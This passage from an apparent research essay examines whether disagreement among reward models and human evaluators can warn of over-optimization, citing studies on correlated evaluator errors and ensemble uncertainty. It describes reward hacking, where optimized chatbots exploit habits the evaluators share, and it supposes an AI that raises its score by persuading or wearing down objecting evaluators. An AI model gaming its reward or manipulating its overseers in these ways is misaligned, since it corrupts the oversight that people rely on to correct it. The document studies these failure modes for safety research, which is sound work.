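In the earlier example, A gets four votes and B gets one, so the entropy is 0.50, compared with 0 for a unanimous vote. Each model only picks a favorite, so its constants and scale don't matter. The method splits each batch of prompts by level of disagreement, sends the high-disagreement group to an outside judge, and has the ensemble label the rest.

A small Qwen model trained with AERO using 31,500 outside judgments won 15.3% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, as judged by another language model with a correction for length. The closest earlier method reached 14.2% with 45,300 judgments. On two Llama models, the methods performed almost equally well, but AERO again used fewer judgments, by about a third or more. Sending the same share of prompts to the outside judge at random gave worse results, so the disagreement identified prompts where a judgment was useful.

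This is good evidence that disagreement can reveal a lack of data. The outside judge was a reward model that always gave the same verdict on the same pair, so one query was enough to settle any pair. If people were divided over a pair, one more person's judgment would not settle it.

AERO also drops ambiguous pairs, those for which the models' predictions are, on average, too close to even (roughly, a 29% to 71% chance of winning for each response). With human judges, this filter would tend to discard comparisons on which people split 60–40, if the models had learned the split. The chatbot would then get no direct training on many of the questions that divide people most. This avoids pushing it toward either side but doesn't settle what it should say when someone asks one of those questions. Removing the filter made only a small difference in the experiments, but they didn't test its effect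 on human disagreement because the judge's preferences never varied.

These methods all depend on how well an ensemble's spread reflects its errors. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles of small output layers and of larger add-ons to a language model, and found that none was consistently best. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that only added a new output layer did much better on a model that had already learned to predict preferences.

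*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' ranges of plausible scores don't overlap. A comparison can therefore count as uncertain even when every model in the ensemble gives the same response the higher score, which is also a weakness of Gert's ranges of preference strengths. Centering makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Adding annotators' disagreement

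The ensembles described so far lose track of disagreement among people once they have learned its average. Singha measures it separately and combines it with an ensemble's spread. If an action has an average estimated value μ, the adjusted value is

μ / (1 + λ(α·s_m + β·s_h))

where s_m is the standard deviation across the ensemble's value estimates, s_h is the standard deviation across annotators' ratings, and α and β set their relative weights. When μ is positive, more disagreement lowers the score. When μ is negative, dividing it brings it closer to zero, so disagreement raises the score. An action worth −2 would rise to −1 if the denominator were 2. The formula therefore works as a penalty only if someone has placed the zero point below the values of all the actions that matter.

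Singha tested the method in a grid world with a goal worth 10 points and a trap that gave an observed reward of 4 but was harmful under the true objective. An ordinary learning agent entered the trap about 16 times in the final evaluation. Discounting values by the ensemble's spread alone cut this to 4, discounting by the annotators' spread alone cut it to 9, and using both cut it to about zero. An agent that calculated both spreads but didn't use them to discount values still entered the trap 13.5 times.

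But the three annotators were programs that Singha had set up to disagree at the trap. One gave steady ratings close to the truth, another always rated the trap moderately attractive, and the third gave it ratings that varied wildly. The result therefore shows only that the formula can use such disagreement when it exists. The trap also had a true value, which two of the annotators got wrong, so their disagreement came from error rather than from a question that human values leave open.

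## When evaluators agree and are wrong

If Singha's three simulated annotators had all found the trap equally attractive, their ratings would have had no spread and the disagreement penalty would have been zero. According to premise 2, evaluators disagree wherever values are unsettled. The premise fails when values are unsettled about an outcome but every evaluator happens to approve of it. Most experiments study a slightly different failure, in which one answer is clearly better and all the evaluators prefer another. This second failure doesn't contradict premise 2, but in both cases disagreement provides no warning to an optimizer that relies on it.

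### The error that disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each evaluator's error into a shared part and an individual part. In a simple version, evaluator j gives an answer the score

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that every evaluator makes, and uⱼ is evaluator j's own error. Subtracting the average score leaves uⱼ − ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Both q and c cancel, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors. The average score, however, contains the shared error in full.

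Suppose there are J evaluators, each evaluator's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If we measure disagreement by the average squared distance from the mean score, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

The table gives both for five evaluators whose errors have a variance of 1.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
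|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average's error variance and the evaluators' disagreement always add up to 1. At a correlation of 0.8, the average is barely more reliable than a single evaluator, yet the low disagreement makes it look trustworthy. With uncorrelated errors, the evaluators disagree five times as much and their average is far more accurate. Adding evaluators with the same 0.8 correlation would hardly help, since even a thousand would only reduce the average's error variance from 0.84 to 0.80.

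Disagreement can still be useful within one ensemble. The formulas hold σ² fixed, but individual errors are usually larger for some answers than others, and disagreement can help find those answers.

An optimizer makes the shared error more harmful because it tends to select overestimated answers. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the overestimate when extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If the error in the evaluators' mean score has variance v, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average. For 32 answers, the limit is about 1.2 when the five evaluators' errors are uncorrelated and 2.4 when the correlation is 0.8. An error that raised the scores of all answers to a prompt equally would add to the overestimate but wouldn't change which answer scores highest.

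No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Suppose every evaluator gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1. Those may be the true qualities. Or the true qualities may be 1 for A and 3 for B, with every evaluator overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, but the better answer is different. More generally, let h be any function that averages zero over the possible answers. If we add h to each answer's true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does anything calculated from them. To find the shared error, we need information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

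The experiments with real reward models gave modest results. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, and five reward models from three families scored them. Of the 120 problems reserved for testing, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. Picking the answer with the highest average score found a correct one for 12 problems, compared with 9 when using only the reward model that had looked best beforehand. Ranking answers by their minimum score or penalizing disagreement found 13. In a separate test, four reward models from the same three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

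### Reward models that share a habit

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors using models of up to 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times on human judgments. This gave them 25 reward models for each combination of three model sizes and three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The 25 models were about equally good on data like their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

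Optimization made the differences between the reward models more visible. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 Reddit summaries was best. Models that shared a reward model's pretraining rated its top choice more highly than models that didn't. The reward models also agreed less as a chatbot trained against one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak. These results are encouraging so far for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning.

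Ensembles of five then did better than single models. The table shows how often a summary chosen by the largest reward models beat one from the starting model.

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes. A language model that was not trained on those comparisons detected more over-optimization than the judge did in the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning.

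Some habits persisted even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. When a chatbot was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members alone. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so people had shown no obvious preference for them. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries from a model trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating anything false.

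A list can be a good answer, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half the answers got worse. But the ensemble couldn't discourage the change, because a penalty on disagreement has no effect when all the members reward the same habit.

### Why models trained alike extrapolate alike

Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, so they are most alike where those comparisons provide the least information. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a chatbot's answers that far from the data.

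*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason evaluators can agree and be wrong. Across eight image and text datasets, a network's predictions often approached a single constant as its inputs became less like its training data. The constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. An unfamiliar input matches the patterns in the network's weights poorly, so its signal fades from layer to layer, and the output comes mostly from fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer. Networks trained on the same labels have about the same best guess, so they should agree about sufficiently unfamiliar inputs. Reward models whose scores center on zero would all score a bizarre answer near zero, which would make it look average and undisputed.

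Kang and colleagues didn't test reward models, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. An optimizer's answers may be more like adversarial inputs than random oddities. The explanation also can't account for the lists, which received high scores rather than average ones.

Pretraining is another source of shared errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models on identical comparisons,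 the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many didn't remove the difference between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen.

Five reward models fine-tuned from one copy of Gemma would probably all rank love above freedom. People's values don't settle which should rank higher, so premise 2 would be false here. The reward models would agree because they were all trained on the same text before they were trained on any human judgments.

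Gleave and Irving had already suspected that shared pretraining was a problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained model, giving each copy a new random output layer and training it on a random half of the comparisons. To measure the ensemble's errors exactly, they used a simulated judge with known preferences. The ensemble's spread was only weakly correlated with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and never more than 0.36, even with 42.

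In a test with human judgments, Gleave and Irving used the spread of the ensemble's predictions to choose which comparisons to learn from, which worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. The ensemble could therefore estimate how often it would be wrong overall, but its spread was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The more recent AERO method did beat random selection, so disagreement between reward models isn't always this uninformative. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead of one, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

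### Nine judges, two votes

We might expect models from different companies to make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

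The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would give an average of the same reliability, is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

This number could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar models we added. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

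All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Each pair had two possible wrong answers, so the nine could all be wrong and still disagree. Of the 319 unanimous verdicts Kohli reports, 290 were correct, so all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. A disagreement measure would have flagged those 22 and missed the 29.

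Disagreement was still informative, since the panel's error rate was 9.1% when the models were unanimous and 36.9% when they weren't. But nine independent judges would be wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, so agreement among these models was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and on those, a "wrong" answer may just be a minority reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people gave the same label. The ambiguous pairs also provide a fairly direct test of premise 2. Disagreement among the models was only weakly correlated with disagreement among people, with a rank correlation of 0.30.

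A majority vote can be wrong even when disagreement among the evaluators would have given a warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in nearly every case where the vote was wrong, at least one model disagreed with the majority. But if only one model in 15 disagrees, the spread is small, and so is the penalty on an optimizer.

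Evaluator models may agree on wrong answers more often as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that harder questions don't explain much of this.

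### Agreement among people

People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people labeling the sentence pairs were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But Kohli treats the majority's label as correct, so if most people made the same mistake, the dissenters would be counted as wrong.

Forecasts avoid this problem because we eventually learn who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three companies' models on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Part of any such correlation also comes from luck rather than bias. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always have identical errors, although neither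 has made a mistake.

Moral questions have no such resolution date, and people have agreed on some moral views that hardly anyone now defends. In a 1958 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. If we count everyone else as disapproving, the chance that two random Americans disagreed was about 8% in 1958 and 11% in 2021. A disagreement measure would have rated the question as slightly more settled in 1958 than in 2021, even though the majority disapproved in 1958 and approved in 2021.

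How to describe the earlier consensus depends on whether true values exist. Someone who believes in them can say that most Americans in 1958 were mistaken. Someone like Steiner, who doesn't, could say that these Americans' disapproval conflicted with other things they valued, such as fairness, and that they could have resolved the conflict in different ways. On that view, the comparison was unsettled even though nearly everyone gave the same answer, and premise 2 fails. Either way, the low disagreement was poor evidence that the verdict would survive reflection. A panel today could be in the same position on another question, perhaps the treatment of animals or of programs that may be conscious, and we couldn't detect this from their ratings.

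Evaluators can agree on a wrong answer without making any moral error, because they all lack the same fact. Suppose an AI proposes a cheap new pesticide, and a panel unanimously approves it after reading a report on its effect on harvests. If the report omits that the chemical will poison the groundwater in twenty years, the panel will be wrong, and replacing its members with other people who read the same report won't help.

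Judges can also take the same shortcut. Gleave and Irving describe a project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that mostly copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought the labelers were short of time and preferred copied text because it was a quick sign of accuracy. More labelers under the same time pressure would have agreed with the original labelers.

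Rewarding an AI for low disagreement gives it a reason to reduce disagreement. Suppose half of a large panel rates a plan 8 and the other half rates it 2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so a rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean gives the plan a score of 2. If the AI persuades the objectors to rate the plan 8, the score rises by 6. The mean rises by only 3, so the penalty doubles the incentive to persuade them. The AI would gain even by persuading everyone to rate the plan 5, which leaves the mean unchanged but raises the penalized score from 2 to 5.

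Good evidence can persuade people to agree, as the tumor test could for the doctors. But the ratings would look the same if someone had merely worn the doctors down. Even ordinary conversation can make people agree without good evidence. Spiro cites research in which seeing other people's estimates made a group's opinions less diverse and its average less accurate. Spiro also tested whether ChatGPT had pulled human forecasters toward the models' predictions and found no clear effect, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

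### Remedies and their costs

**Different evaluators.** If evaluators' errors are less correlated, more of the total error shows up as disagreement. Halving the average correlation in Kohli's panel to 0.20 would raise the number of effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. But it is hard to find evaluators whose errors are less correlated. Pretraining several models from scratch helped Eisenstein and colleagues, but it multiplies the most expensive part of training. Mixing model families is cheaper, and an ensemble built on both Llama and Gemma would at least reveal that love and freedom compete. But when Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. In the full panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies.

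In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve math problems by maximizing the average approval of evaluators from four families. Its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the evaluators' approval kept rising. The experiment didn't penalize disagreement, so we can't tell from it whether a penalty would have caught the decline.

Training evaluators to disagree can also make them less accurate. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers and other networks with varying pressure to disagree. The pressure improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, mainly because it disturbed predictions that were already confident and correct. Combining networks of different designs gave a slight gain, but using more powerful networks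 helped far more, even though they disagreed less. Abe and colleagues measured how well the ensembles predicted, but a developer who wants disagreement to serve as a warning might accept less accurate predictions if the disagreement became more informative. More disagreement isn't always more informative, since an evaluator that gave random scores would add disagreement but no information.

Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that finding an error the evaluators share requires checking against something other than their scores, such as the correct answer to a math problem or a set of tests for a program. The pesticide panel needed a groundwater study. Such checks are slow or expensive, so they can cover only a sample of answers.

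Using a stronger reward model as the reference distorts the measurement, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If we judge five evaluators against one noisy reference, its mistakes appear in all five measured errors and look exactly like an error the evaluators share. Two references with independent mistakes would solve this, because only the evaluators' real shared error would show up against both, but such references are hard to find. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. Even on math problems with known answers, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful guarantee about the remaining error, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would take about 100,000.

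People's judgments need a different kind of check. A developer could protect against persuasion by asking some judges who have had no contact with the AI, but they would also miss any true things it would have told them. I don't know of any check on moral consensus that works like an answer key. The closest substitutes are longer reflection and a wider panel, and both rely on more human judgment.

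Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far an answer lies from the human comparisons. This would help most where models agree only because none of them has seen anything similar. It might not have caught the lists, because lists made up about 8% of the training data and only their frequency became unusual. A KL penalty does respond to a change in frequency, but the chatbots' training already included one. The three settings that Sahoo and colleagues tested suggest that holding a model closer to its starting point may not help either.

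Kang and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefit without measuring distance. They trained classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always guessing the same one would earn −3.5 on average, so someone who can't see the input should abstain. As inputs become stranger and the network falls back on its default, it abstains more often. A reward model with a low default score might similarly give strange inputs low scores, but an optimizer could still search for the exceptions.

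Adding distance to disagreement also brings back the main drawback of distance. A rule that calls for caution when either measure is high will penalize everything new, including the end of malaria. It will also miss errors that are both familiar and widely shared. In 1958, disapproval of interracial marriage was an old attitude that nearly everyone held, so neither measure would have flagged it.
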